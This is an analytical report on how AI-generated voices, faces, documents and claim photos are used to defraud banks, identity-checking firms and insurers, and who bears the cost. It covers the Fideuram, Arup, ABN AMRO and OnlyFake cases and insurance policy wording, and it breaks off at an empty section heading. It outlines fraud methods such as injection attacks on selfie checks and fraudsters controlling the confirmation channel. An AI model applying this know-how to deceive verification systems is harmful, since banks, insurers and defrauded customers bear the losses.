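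The fraud seems repeatable. Milan prosecutors are investigating two more cases in which callers used cloned voices on bank staff. In May 2026 a manager at one bank authorised payments of about €24 million, part of which investigators recovered in Barcelona. A smaller bank lost about €2 million, partly recovered in Croatia. La Stampa identifies the two victims as Banca Ifis and a cooperative bank. The three inquiries are not linked so far, which suggests that more than one group is using the method.

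A loss that Intesa absorbs in a day or so is more serious for a bank the size of Ifis. Ifis's net profit for the first half of 2026 was only €8 million after write-downs, according to Zazoom's *Truffa Fideuram le frodi digitali in crescita del 76%* (2026), so the €24 million loss, before recoveries, was three times that. The public learned about the Fideuram fraud only in late September, so any warning that Ifis's staff had in May must have come through private channels.

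Zazoom also carries Corriere della Sera's report that digital fraud in Italy rose from €152 million to €269 million, figures that a bank workers' union calculated from police data. Fraudsters took €95 million from Fideuram in a single operation, more than a third of the higher total, so one or two cases of this size could produce most of such a rise even if ordinary customers lost no more than before.

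Cloned voices have reached bank customers too. In 2025 fraudsters copied the voice of Italy's defence minister and asked business owners for money to free journalists who they falsely claimed were being held by kidnappers in the Middle East. Massimo Moratti, the former chairman of the football club Inter, sent almost €1 million. ANSA's *Crosetto fraud suspect has grave criminal record history* (2025) reports that investigators found nearly €1 million in Dutch accounts, and prosecutors returned nearly all of Moratti's money. The money was easier to recover because it was still in a bank, whereas the missing Fideuram money had already been converted into cryptocurrency.

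### A video meeting in Hong Kong

In the best-known earlier case, early in 2024, fraudsters used a faked face and voice to get an employee of Arup, a British engineering firm, to pay out about $25 million in Hong Kong. Il Post, which mistakenly describes the victim as a financial institution, reports that the employee was suspicious of an initial message about a confidential transaction. The fraudsters then invited the employee to a video conference, where a deepfake of the firm's chief financial officer confirmed the request.

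The employee sensibly doubted the message, but the meeting removed the doubt. For most of the history of video calls, seeing and hearing a manager was better evidence than reading an email, and staff who asked for it were being careful. At both Arup and Fideuram, the fraudsters also chose the channel used for confirmation. A firm can forbid this at little expense by requiring staff to make the confirming call themselves, but the rule slows every genuine urgent payment and only works if it also applies to the chairman.

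### Which tools made the fakes?

| Case | Who carried the loss | Change to the check | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyds test, 2023 | nobody | none announced in the bank's reply | specialised voice product (ElevenLabs) |
| Santander and Halifax tests, 2024 | nobody | none announced in the banks' replies | unknown; an expert made the clone |
| Arup, 2024 | Arup, about $25 million | unknown | unknown |
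| Moratti, 2025 | Moratti, until prosecutors returned nearly all of it | no bank check involved | unknown |
| Fideuram, 2026 | Intesa, €36–42 million | unknown; the bank declined to comment | unknown |
| Banca Ifis, 2026 | the bank, whatever it doesn't recover of €24 million | unknown | unknown |
| Cooperative bank, 2026 | the bank, whatever it doesn't recover of €2 million | unknown | unknown |

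Only the Lloyds test names its tool, a specialised voice product, so none of these cases is evidence that the release of a general-purpose model broke a bank's check. A general-purpose model may have written the WhatsApp message or the emails to Fideuram, but it would have added little, because a fluent Italian speaker could have written them in an hour and the voice was harder to produce.

Victims can rarely find out which tool a fraudster used. If nobody recorded the call, there is nothing to examine, and even a recording might show only that the speech was synthetic. If a court convicts the people behind the Fideuram fraud, the trial may reveal which tool they used. Until then, Intesa couldn't pursue the developer even if the law allowed it, because it doesn't know who the developer is.

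### Consent checks in voice-cloning products

After Cox made his clone, ElevenLabs began requiring users to verify their identity before using its more powerful voice tools. This raises c, the cost of an attempt in the deterrence inequality, by making the fraudster easier to trace. But a verified user can still upload somebody else's voice.

Consent checks address that gap, with varying strictness. The weakest is a box the user ticks to declare that they have permission. A stronger version asks the speaker to read a particular sentence aloud and compares the recording with the uploaded sample. This comparison is a form of voice authentication, with the same kind of threshold and the same two kinds of error, so better clones weaken it as well as the bank's check.

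Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, examined six voice-cloning products in 2025. Four of them, including ElevenLabs, accepted a user's declaration that the speaker had agreed and had no technical means of confirming it. The other two, from Descript and Resemble AI, made unauthorised cloning harder. Voice companies change their products often, so these results may be out of date, but they came two years after the Lloyds test, when the whole industry knew about the problem.

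Stricter checks would also have limits. McElroy told IT Brew that criminals can train their own models even if companies like ElevenLabs invest in preventing harm. A consent check therefore works best against casual fraudsters, who might target a relative or former employer, and less well against a group able to move €95 million through several countries. It also gets in the way of honest users who have lost their voice to illness and want to rebuild it from old recordings, because they can't read out a sentence to prove consent.

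Voice companies also have little reason to add strict checks, because the savings from a prevented fraud go to a bank like Fideuram, which isn't their customer.

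## What do faked documents and faces cost identity-checking firms and their clients?

A voice check compares a caller with a recording that the bank already holds. When somebody opens an account, the bank has nothing on file to compare, so it must establish who is applying. DNB, the Dutch central bank, calls banks gatekeepers that must by law know who their customers are, where their money comes from and what they intend to do with an account. These know-your-customer (KYC) checks used to mean taking a passport to a branch. Many banks now do them through a phone app, and the applicant supplies all the pictures.

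### Opening an account from home

The applicant first photographs an identity document. Software reads the text, compares the layout with a template for that kind of document and checks that the numbers are consistent, which catches careless forgeries. Some apps also read the chip in a modern passport. The chip holds the photograph and a digital signature from the issuing state. A forger can't produce that signature without the state's secret key, however good the picture looks.

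Next the applicant takes a selfie, and software scores how closely it matches the document photograph. A liveness check then tests whether the face belongs to a real person in front of the camera, perhaps by asking the applicant to turn their head or by analysing how light falls on the skin. The bank also looks up the name, address and document number in credit files, sanctions lists and registers of stolen documents. Employees review the applications that the software can't settle.

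Fraudsters can use generated images for the document photograph, the selfie, or both. They can submit these images in two ways, which need different defences. In a presentation attack, the fraudster shows a fake to the camera, such as a printed face or a picture on a screen. A liveness check can look for flat surfaces or the glow of a display. In an injection attack, the fraudster feeds a prepared image into the data stream in place of the camera's output. The image contains no screen or paper to detect, so the bank has to establish that it came from a real camera on an unmodified device. A liveness check tested only on masks and printouts may do very badly against injection attacks, and its test scores would not reflect this.

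### Forty-seven accounts at ABN AMRO

In 2025 a Dutch man opened dozens of accounts in other people's names at ABN AMRO, one of the largest Dutch banks. The bank's app required a photo of an identity document and a selfie. According to DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026), he sent doctored images of his own face. He found some of the documents on social media and got others by requesting a copy of their ID from people who had answered an advertisement for a flat in Amsterdam.

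The face match compared two pictures, and the applicant had supplied both. *The ABN AMRO Bank Case* (Patishman, 2026) describes the method as altering real documents and real selfies just enough to get through. Patishman works for Regula, which sells document checks, so he has an interest in the conclusion that matching faces isn't enough, though the case does support it. Reading the passport's chip would probably have stopped most of these applications, since people who reply to an advertisement for a flat send a copy of their passport and keep the original. Comparing each new selfie with earlier ones might also have worked, because they were all altered pictures of the same man, but the bank would then have had to search the faces of all its customers.

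ABN AMRO's staff noticed the fraud when the man submitted a woman's ID with a selfie that still looked like a man, according to iProov (2026), a company that sells face checks. Their investigation then uncovered the other accounts. Border police later stopped him and found envelopes of debit cards and PINs, dozens of fake IDs, and chat logs in which he had asked ChatGPT how to get past the bank's security. The logs are the only sign of a general-purpose model in the case. They don't prove that any answer helped him, and nobody has publicly identified the tool that altered the faces.

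He denied everything, telling the court that he had photographed himself for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos and that somebody else had taken over his computer remotely and created the images. In March the Amsterdam district court ordered further investigation. Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026) reports that on 17 June 2026 the court sentenced him to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended. The court put the number of accounts at 47, one more than prosecutors had counted. The case may not be over. Omroep Flevoland's *Almeerder (38) langer vast voor oplichting bank* describes a second man, whom police arrested on 28 October on suspicion of defrauding a bank with forged IDs. The broadcaster doesn't name the bank, but a co-suspect of this man received the same sentence as the first man in the same month, so the cases may be connected.

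### The bank lost little

The court ordered the man to pay ABN AMRO a little over €13,000, according to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026). That is roughly €280 an account, and prosecutors had asked for less than half as much. A bogus account may cost the bank that opened it little, because its main use is to receive money stolen elsewhere. According to Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026), the man's accounts were used for bank-helpdesk fraud, in which a caller pretends to be from the victim's bank. The people deceived by those calls lost money through the failure of an identity check they had never used, at a bank that may not have been theirs.

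The flat-hunters were also harmed, though no damages award reflects it. Each now has a bank account in their name that has held criminal money, and may have to explain it to the police, a lender or another bank.

Regulators give ABN AMRO a stronger reason to buy a better check than its direct losses, which alone would give it little. In 2021 the bank paid €480 million to settle accusations that it had broken anti-money-laundering law for years, according to the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *ABN AMRO pays EUR 480 million on account of serious shortcomings* (2021). In July 2026 DNB fined it another €8.5 million for weak monitoring of some high-risk customers between September 2023 and September 2024, according to Central Banking's *DNB fines ABN Amro €8.5m for AML shortcomings*. Neither penalty concerned the deepfake accounts, but the smaller one was more than 600 times the damages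 in the deepfake case.

Penalties on this scale push banks to improve their procedures in the ways supervisors expect. Supervisors mostly judge whether a bank's controls were adequate, so a bank that follows the guidance and is still fooled by a new kind of fake may well escape a fine. The victims of the helpdesk callers lose the same amount whether or not the bank is fined.

### OnlyFake and the $15 passport

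404 Media's *Inside the Underground Site Where ‘Neural Networks’ Churn Out Fake IDs* exposed OnlyFake, a website that sold pictures of identity documents, in early 2024. For $15, reporters got a convincing photo of a California driving licence lying on a carpet, with a name, address and signature of their choosing. They used another of the site's documents to pass the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. The owner said the site used "neural networks" and could make up to 20,000 documents a day. The site went offline soon after the article appeared.

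OnlyFake's owner was Yuriy Nazarenko, a Ukrainian whom Cox (2026) interviewed after his release from prison for *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin*. Nazarenko began by editing passport scans by hand, and a good one could take him a week. He then made templates, and later a website that filled them with details customers typed in. He added generative AI only after the site was working. Ordinary automation may therefore explain most of the fall in cost from a week's labour to $15, which makes OnlyFake weaker evidence about AI than its advertising suggested.

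The low price mattered regardless of its cause. If an anonymous exchange account is worth $300 to a money launderer, a $15 document pays for itself when one attempt in twenty succeeds. Cox reports that buyers included North Korean IT workers hiding their identities, so some of the cost probably reached employers as well as banks.

In *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York counted at least 10,000 OnlyFake documents between about 2021 and 2024, covering all fifty states and passports from about 56 other countries. Romania extradited Nazarenko in September 2025, and in February 2026 he pleaded guilty and agreed to forfeit $1.2 million. At $15 each, 10,000 documents would have brought in only $150,000, so he either sold far more than prosecutors could count or had other income from the site.

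The creator of the OnlyFake website faced a maximum of 15 years in prison. In June 2026 a judge sentenced him to the year he had already spent in jail, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*. The money he forfeited goes to the US government. Federal law lets victims apply for a share, but a bank would first have to discover that it had accepted one of the site's fake documents. Copycat sites followed, and the FBI has shut some down.

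### After the image models of 2025

OnlyFake was a specialised service that customers had to find and pay in cryptocurrency. In March 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a much better image generator as part of GPT-4o, its general-purpose model, and rival developers followed. Within days people were posting fake receipts and identity cards. Borys Musielak, a Polish technology investor, made a replica of his own passport in about five minutes and predicted that many automated checks would accept it.

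Copying a passport one already owns is easier than forging one for an invented person. The forgeries in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* mainly threatened firms that check only a document's general appearance. A firm that reads a passport's chip doesn't have to rely on the picture. Newer models will probably imitate texture better, but they can't produce the chip's digital signature.

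There is much less evidence about losses. iProov describes a Hong Kong ring that made 44 account applications, close to the ABN AMRO number and just as small beside the millions of accounts large banks open. As with cloned voices, banks can count only the fakes they catch. Neither case shows that a particular model release caused a rise in bogus accounts, and no public figure for such a rise exists.

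### What the authorities require

In November 2024, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) issued an alert saying that banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023, especially in identity documents. It listed warning signs, such as a photograph that doesn't fit the stated date of birth or a face that also appears in an online gallery of AI-generated portraits. The alert created no new legal duties, but FinCEN asked banks to put a set phrase in their reports of such cases so that investigators could find them.

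In 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the fourth edition of its digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4. Earlier editions dealt mainly with fakes shown to a camera. The new one also requires firms that verify people remotely to guard against fake images fed directly into their software and to check what they receive for signs of manipulation. Services that verify people for US federal agencies must follow the guidelines. Banks don't have to, but vendors that want government work often sell them the same product.

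The European Banking Authority's guidelines on remote onboarding have applied since October 2023. When no employee takes part in the check, the bank has to use a liveness check and reliable face matching. It must also assess the system before adopting it and monitor it afterwards. A new EU anti-money-laundering regulation will apply directly in every member state from July 2027. British regulations let a firm rely on an electronic identity process only if it is secure from fraud and gives enough assurance that applicants are who they claim to be. Industry guidance approved by the Treasury recommends an additional check against impersonation when a firm verifies someone electronically.

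All these measures put the work on the firm that checks identity. The bank buys the injection controls, pays for the assessments and writes the reports, while none of the measures requires anything of the developer of an image model.

### Will the EU's labels help?

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect that it is artificial. People who use AI to make a deepfake must disclose that they used it. These duties were to start in August 2026 under the Act's original timetable.

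Jakimenko (2026), in *New anti-deepfake rules ignore a key risk AI creates for banks*, argues that the Act's lack of rules on identity verification is a serious gap. Disrupts' *Fintech built its front door around a face* discusses five ways to beat a face check with her and concludes that the Act stops none of them. Jakimenko founded Cyberette, a deepfake-detection company, and gains if banks decide that labels won't protect them.

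She is plainly right about the duty to disclose. Someone already forging documents won't disclose it, and the threat of another penalty adds little to a 30-month sentence. The duty to mark output is a harder case because it falls on the developer. If a mainstream image service marks every picture, fraudsters who use it leave a trace without choosing to, and a bank that checks for the mark will catch the careless ones at almost no cost.

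Nobody knows how many fraudsters are careless. Suppose 40% of forged selfies came from services that mark their output, and half the marks survived until the bank received the picture. The bank would catch 20% of the fakes, and the price of a successful attempt would rise by a quarter, because a fraudster would need five attempts where four were enough before. That would help, but it wouldn't have changed much at $15 a document. The share caught would also fall as fraudsters learned which services to avoid. They could run an open-weight model on their own computers, where no provider can require a mark. The Act also exempts tools that only assist with standard editing, and it could be hard to tell whether that exemption covers a lightly altered selfie.

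A genuine applicant's selfie might also carry a mark, because some phones retouch pictures with AI. A bank could reasonably send marked images to a reviewer but shouldn't refuse them outright.

The AI Act does leave a gap, and even omits ordinary one-to-one identity verification from its list of high-risk biometric uses. But banking law covers much of the same ground, and a bank that neglects its checks already faces fines like the one ABN AMRO paid. The two bodies of law are not linked, for example by a duty on developers to tell banks how to detect the marks they put in AI-generated content.

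### When the vendor's check fails

Most banks buy at least part of their identity check from a specialist vendor, but they remain responsible for it. Under British regulations, a firm that outsources its customer checks is still liable for any failure to apply them. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks since January 2025, likewise keeps them responsible for technology they outsource.

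The bank might then try to recover the money from the vendor, but software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at a year's fees and exclude indirect losses. If a bank pays €1 a check for 500,000 checks a year, the cap is €500,000. With a fine the size of DNB's in July, the bank would still have €8 million to pay, even if the contract covered fines and the bank could prove that the vendor's mistake caused the whole fine. The people whom fraudsters robbed through the false accounts have no contract with the vendor.

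A vendor can argue that the client decides how to use the product. After the OKX test, 404 Media asked Jumio, an identity-checking firm that reportedly supplied part of the exchange's system, about the result. Jumio's chief technology officer, Stuart Wells, blamed OKX's infrastructure, according to Biometric Update's *A big box retail version of synthetic ID has shaken some*, and OKX said it was investigating. Wells could have been right, since a client can choose loose settings to please customers or leave out a step to save money. An outsider can't tell who was at fault without seeing the settings and the contract, and both are private.

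Vendors lose clients when a check fails, but like the CAPTCHA vendors, they can sell a replacement, usually one that better detects injected images. iProov and Regula both used the ABN AMRO case to argue that a bank needs more than a face match. They may be right, but much of the detailed public commentary on these frauds comes from vendors like them.

### The honest applicant's share

Suppose a bank receives a million applications a year, and one in a thousand is a forgery. It adds a detector that catches 90% of forgeries and wrongly flags 2% of honest applicants. The detector catches 900 forgeries and flags 19,980 honest people, or about 22 for each forgery caught. At ten minutes a case, reviewing everyone flagged takes about 3,500 hours, roughly a year's work for two employees.

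That costs the bank little, but it puts a greater burden on applicants. Nearly 20,000 people have to wait, and some are asked for further documents. If a tenth of them give up, 2,000 honest people go to another bank or go without an account. That group would probably include a disproportionate number of people with an old phone, a worn passport or a ten-year-old photograph, as well as refugees and others whose documents the software has rarely processed, because they are more likely to fail the check. Requiring a chip reading would be a better defence against fakes than adding another detector, but it would be even harder on people whose documents have no chip.

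When a bank adds a video selfie and a second document to its checks, it also holds more data that a thief could steal. This matters because the ABN AMRO fraud used copies of real IDs. Landlords, employers and websites often ask for such copies, and each copy could be used to open another false account.

The EU hopes to reduce the copying with digital identity wallets, which member states are due to offer by the end of 2026 and banks will have to accept about a year later. A wallet sends the bank a signed statement from the state, so the bank no longer has to judge a photograph. Taxpayers will bear much of the cost of building the wallets. A wallet is only as reliable as the check the state makes before issuing it. Wallets are also voluntary, so banks will still have to run the old process for people without one, and fraudsters will presumably keep applying that way.

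## How are insurers hit, both as payers of claims and as sellers of cover?

An insurer can lose money to a fake in two ways. It may pay a claim because it relied on a photograph, invoice or medical report that looked genuine, much as ABN AMRO relied on selfies. It may also have sold a policy to a firm that a fraudster has robbed, in which case it has promised to cover part of the firm's loss, and how much depends on the policy's wording.

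### Photographs replaced the visit

Motor insurers used to send an adjuster to look at a damaged car. Many now ask the customer for photographs, because an adjuster can assess 15 to 20 vehicles a day that way and only three or four in person, according to VentaVid's *AI-Generated Insurance Fraud* (2026), a vendor's audit of industry statistics. By 2017 Allstate, a large American insurer, was assessing about half of drivable vehicles from photographs. It had cut handling time to one day, from five to seven, and had replaced more than 500 field jobs.

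An adjuster's visit also confirmed, though nobody had planned it that way, that the damage was on that car, in that place, on that day. A photograph alone doesn't establish any of this. Returning to visits would be expensive because, at the middle of each range, an insurer with 1,000 claims a day needs about 286 adjusters to make visits, compared with about 57 to work from photographs.

Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3 can fabricate the kind of photorealistic images that insurers accept as evidence for claims. Such models may matter more in insurance fraud than in identity fraud, because the person tempted to cheat is often an ordinary customer. A driver with a scratched door doesn't need a site like OnlyFake and may already have an AI editor on the phone that took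 the picture. In Verisk's *State of Insurance Fraud Study* (2026), 57% of 1,000 American consumers had used AI editing tools, and 36% said they were at least somewhat likely to make a small, rule-bending edit to strengthen a claim. These answers don't show how many people actually do it, and Verisk sells fraud detection to insurers.

### Edited pictures and generated ones

Most published cases involve a genuine photograph that somebody changed. Allianz UK (2026) describes a claim for a cracked van bumper, with a false repair invoice for about £1,000. The fraudsters had taken the picture from the van owner's business page on social media and added the crack with AI. In another case, a claimant wanted £80,000 for a flooded kitchen. Investigators noticed inconsistent ripples and reflections that didn't match the cabinets, and found that the kitchen had never flooded.

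Insurers also receive wholly generated evidence. VentaVid's list includes AI-generated X-rays sent to a German pet insurer and a Norwegian claim for glasses that had three arms in the photograph. Insurers can only publicise the fakes they catch, so these cases probably make the typical forgery look clumsier than it is.

Nobody has published how common either kind is. VentaVid searched 18 insurance markets and found no measurement of the share of claim photographs that people had altered or generated with AI. The popular figure that 20% to 30% of claims contain AI-altered media comes from two blog posts citing a third company, whose original publication is no longer available. Another popular figure, a 300% rise in "deepfake" claims, comes from a statistic about people using apps to distort real images, videos and documents. Allianz reported in 2024 that such cases had risen 300% from 2022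 into 2023. It published no case numbers with the percentage, so the rise could have been from five cases to twenty.

A lot of false evidence doesn't require AI. In 2023 Verisk examined 768,000 claim images and found 1,967 duplicates, linked to claims that had cost insurers about $5.3 million. One photograph appeared in 44 claims. Swedish insurers found manipulated attachments, such as receipts and photographs with a changed date or place, in 5% of the claims they rejected in 2022, before the image models of 2025.

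### Record totals, fewer cases

British insurers detected £1.34 billion of fraudulent claims in 2025, up 14% in a year, according to Association of British Insurers figures in Actuarial Post's *Insurers detect £1.34 billion of bogus claims*. But the number of cases fell by 2.7%, to 93,900. If easily faked images had caused a surge in false claims, the count would probably have risen, unless insurers were missing most of them.

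Detected travel insurance frauds rose 85% to 4,500, but their total value rose only 16% to £8.6 million, so the average fell from about £3,050 to £1,900. Cheaper forgery would plausibly lead to more and smaller false claims in travel insurance, where claims rely on receipts and medical notes. Better detection of small frauds would have the same effect on the figures, and the association doesn't give a cause.

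Individual insurers also report record fraud totals. Aviva (2026) found £233 million of suspect claims in 2025, but this was its first total to include Direct Line, bought that July. Zurich's British business found £109.3 million of fraudulent claims in twelve months (Simms, 2026). Aviva says more and more claims come with AI-generated images, particularly in motor insurance, but gives no figure. It attributes the rise in the value of motor fraud to people inflating repair costs, car hire and injuries.

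These totals also don't measure insurers' losses. The British figure is the amount that claimants asked for on claims that insurers refused, so a fraudster who asks for £40,000 on a claim worth £12,000 adds the full £40,000. It leaves out what insurers lost by paying claims on fakes they never noticed.

### How the cost reaches honest policyholders

Suppose an insurer with a million policies settles 100,000 claims a year from photographs, and fails to detect 1,000 fakes averaging £2,000 each. It loses £2 million, or £2 a policy. Sending an adjuster to every claim, at an extra £60 a visit, would cost £6 a policy, so it is cheaper for the insurer to keep paying the fake claims and add £2 to each premium. If the number of undetected fakes rose to 4,000, the loss would be £8 a policy, and visits would be cheaper if they caught nearly all the fakes. Honest customers would then pay £6 in their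 premiums for the visits, and those who claimed would wait several more days for their money.

No insurer seems to have announced a premium increase that it blames on AI. In Insurance Business' *UK brokers are not prepared for an AI fraud crisis*, Matt Crabtree, who heads work on financial crime at Allianz UK, said only that premiums "could" be affected if fraud attempts keep rising and some succeed. Verisk surveyed 300 American claims professionals about the next three to five years. Of these, 45% expected stricter proof requirements for claimants, 35% expected higher premiums and 35% expected slower claims. Almost all (99%) had come across altered documents, but that figure doesn't measure how often they did.

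Of the same 300 professionals, 58% were very confident of spotting changes to a real photograph or video, compared with 32% for deepfakes. About a third listed false alarms from detection software among their main problems. Honest people also edit pictures, and 52% of the consumers thought it acceptable to adjust the brightness so that damage shows up better. A detector that reacts to any editing would flag those pictures.

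Sarah Durkin, director of investigation at the claims firm Woodgate & Clark, is worried about people dismissing genuine footage as AI, as O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI*. A claimant whose footage is dismissed has to prove a real loss twice. In Allianz UK's case, someone else pursued a claim in the name of the van's owner, who hadn't made one.

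### When an employee sends the money

A firm that has paid a fraudster will usually claim on its crime or cyber insurance. Crime policies commonly contain a computer-fraud clause, which covers theft by computer, and a funds-transfer clause, which covers thieves instructing the firm's bank without the firm's knowledge. Neither clause fits well when an employee is deceived into paying, because the employee knew about the payment and had authority to make it. Many policies also exclude property that the firm handed over voluntarily, even if it was tricked into doing so.

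Two American appeals courts nonetheless ruled against insurers in July 2018. In *Medidata Solutions v. Federal Insurance*, staff at a software company wired almost $4.8 million abroad after receiving emails that appeared to come from its president and a call from a supposed lawyer. The fraudsters used code that made the company's email system display the president's name and picture. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that this manipulation was computer fraud and that it caused the loss even though employees made the transfer.

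In *American Tooling Center v. Travelers*, a fraudster posing as a Chinese supplier emailed new bank details to a Michigan manufacturer, which then sent about $834,000 it owed the supplier to the wrong accounts. Travelers, the insurer, argued that the computer had not directly caused the loss because staff had taken several steps between reading the emails and paying. The Sixth Circuit disagreed and held that the policy applied. The manufacturer still owed its supplier, and the two had agreed that half of the debt would depend on the outcome of the insurance claim, so the supplier also had a stake in the ruling.

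Neither fraud used AI, and the reasoning may not help a firm deceived by a cloned voice. The court in *Medidata* relied on what the fraudsters had done to the email system, but a voice on an ordinary telephone line changes nothing in the firm's computers. In an earlier case, *Apache v. Great American* (2016), the fraud began with a phone call and an email followed. The Fifth Circuit treated the email as incidental and sided with the insurer. The call and messages that deceived Fideuram's chairman look more like the fraud in *Apache* than the one in *Medidata*, though a court might treat a faked video meeting differently.

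Many insurers now sell separate cover for such payments, usually called social-engineering cover. It settles the argument over wording but has a much lower limit, often between $100,000 and $250,000, on policies that may cover millions for other kinds of theft. Suppose a firm has $5 million of computer-fraud cover and $250,000 of social-engineering cover, each with a $50,000 deductible, and a fraudster uses a cloned voice to trick it into paying out $2 million. If the loss counts as computer fraud, the insurer pays $1.95 million and the firm bears $50,000. If it counts as social engineering, the insurer pays $250,000 and the firm bears $1.75 million. Arup's loss in Hong Kong was about a hundred times the higher of those limits.

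Insurers often make cover conditional on staff confirming new payment details by calling a number already on file. If an employee skips the call because the voice sounded right, the firm may lose even the smaller payout.

### What the new wordings remove and add

Insurers are also rewriting liability policies, which pay when somebody sues the policyholder. The Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts standard forms that American insurers can choose to adopt, and since January 2026 these have included three exclusions for generative AI. Big “I”, an association of insurance agents, reports in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* that the definition of generative AI covers any trained system that can create text, images, audio, video or code.

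| Wording | Policy | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| ISO form CG 40 47 | general liability | removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI |
| ISO form CG 40 48 | general liability | removes only personal and advertising injury |
| ISO form CG 35 08 | products and completed work | removes bodily injury and property damage |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability | removes claims over the use or development of AI, including failure to spot AI content made by others |
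| Coalition's 2024 wording | cyber | confirms that cover for fraudulent transfers includes instructions sent by deepfake |
| Coalition's 2025 wording | cyber | adds the cost of responding to a deepfake that harms the firm's reputation |

The ISO forms change little for a company that has lost money to a fraudster, because liability policies never covered the company's own stolen cash. Nor do they usually cover a customer's lawsuit over a purely financial loss, which is neither an injury nor damage to property. The forms could matter in less obvious cases involving "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel and false arrest. The narrowest form, set out in Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), applies to any such injury "arising out of" generative AI, with no stated limit on whose AI it is. If a shop detained an innocent customer because of a faked video, its insurer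 could argue that the exclusion applied even though the shop had never used generative AI.

Berkley's exclusion goes further. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that it applies when a policyholder fails to identify content that a third party made with AI. An identity-checking vendor that passes a forged face, or an accountant who acts on instructions from an AI imitation of a client, could be sued for that failure. If the firm's professional policy contained this exclusion, the firm would have to pay its own legal costs and any damages. A small firm might be unable to, which would leave its client with the loss.

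Nobody knows yet how many policies contain these exclusions. smartinsuranceai (2026), a blog and so a weak source, says AIG and Great American have also asked state regulators to approve AI exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expects rapid adoption but that some insurers may prefer to charge more and keep the risk. Joe Lam of Verisk, ISO's parent company, helped write the exclusions and argues that without them underwriters might refuse a risky customer altogether. No leading court decision has interpreted them. A policy that doesn't mention AI may cover AI losses simply because nobody thought to exclude them, which insurers call silent cover.

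Explicit cover is rarer. *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge* (Lerner, 2026) reports that the first notices of it are only starting to appear in commercial insurance. The cyber insurer Coalition was early to offer it, with the two wordings in the table. The 2024 wording makes clear that the policy covers deepfakes, but the limit for fraudulent transfers still caps the payment. The 2025 wording pays for forensic analysis, legal help in getting a fake taken down, and public relations. This helps a company when a fake shows its chief executive saying something outrageous, but not when the company has been tricked into wiring $2 million to Hong Kong.

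### Could insurers regulate the developers?

Fire insurers charge less for a building with sprinklers, and some economists and lawyers hope insurers could discipline AI developers in a similar way. A memo, *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, describes three ways to do this. The insurer can make the developer bear part of each loss through a deductible, base premiums on how carefully the developer tests and releases its models, and write safety duties and inspections into the contract.

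The scheme depends on the developer being liable in the first place, since an insurer charges only for claims it expects to pay. Let H be the yearly fraud that a safeguard would prevent, k its cost and q the share of that fraud for which the law makes the developer pay. Ignoring the insurer's margin, the safeguard lowers the premium by q × H, so a developer that looks only at cost adopts it when

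q × H > k

A safeguard that costs $5 million a year and prevents $50 million of fraud is worthwhile for society. But if the developer is liable for 2% of the fraud, adding the safeguard saves it only $1 million in premiums, so it leaves the safeguard out. The premium would change that decision only if the developer's share exceeded 10%. Insurers may help to settle what that share is. Nippon Life has already sued OpenAI over the cost of fighting motions written with ChatGPT, according to reddogsecurity's *Who Pays When It Breaks*.

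Even with full liability, insurers would struggle to set the right price because loss data are scarce, models change within months, and outsiders cannot see much of what makes a developer careful. The memo gives the example of two leading laboratories in the same risk class, only one of which tests thoroughly and releases in stages. If both pay the same premium, the careful one subsidises the other. A developer can also mislead customers by advertising its policy as proof of safety that the insurer never really checked.

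One release could also hit many policyholders at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million a year and almost never more than $25 million. If there is instead a 1% chance a year that a single model defeats all 1,000 firms' checks, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a year when that happens. The memo cites a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024, which disabled about 8.5 million Windows devices and by one estimate could have cost insurers up to $1.5 billion. Fraud would probably spread more slowly, because firms use different checks and criminals need time and accounts to move the money. But insurers can't be sure how much more slowly, and excluding these losses is a cheap way to avoid the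 risk.

The memo also predicts that some developers will take less care once an insurer shares their losses, such as by testing less thoroughly or releasing sooner. Deductibles and higher premiums at renewal reduce that temptation, but for the developer of an open-weight model, the higher premium can affect only the next release.

Insurance doesn't always make developers more careful. A rich developer without cover must pay the whole of any judgment against it, so it may take more care if insurers exclude the risk than if they cover it. The case for compulsory cover is strongest for small developers that could cause losses far beyond what they own, because without insurance they would go bankrupt and their victims would get very little. Insurers would also find it hardest to set premiums for these developers.

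For now, insurers mostly set safety rules for the victims. Some policies pay only if the finance department called back on a known number to verify a payment request, but no developer has had to accept a similar rule as a condition of releasing an image or voice model.

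## What does the possibility of AI fakes cost courts and litigants?

An insurer that doubts a photograph of a damaged car can send somebody to inspect the car. A court often can't check a recording this way, because the conversation or assault is over and the recording is the best evidence left. Courts have dealt with forged letters for centuries, and they rely more on witnesses, cross-examination and punishment for lying than on technical tests. Fakes that are easy to make strain those methods even when nobody has faked anything, because a party can now claim that a genuine recording was made with AI.

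### How a recording gets into evidence

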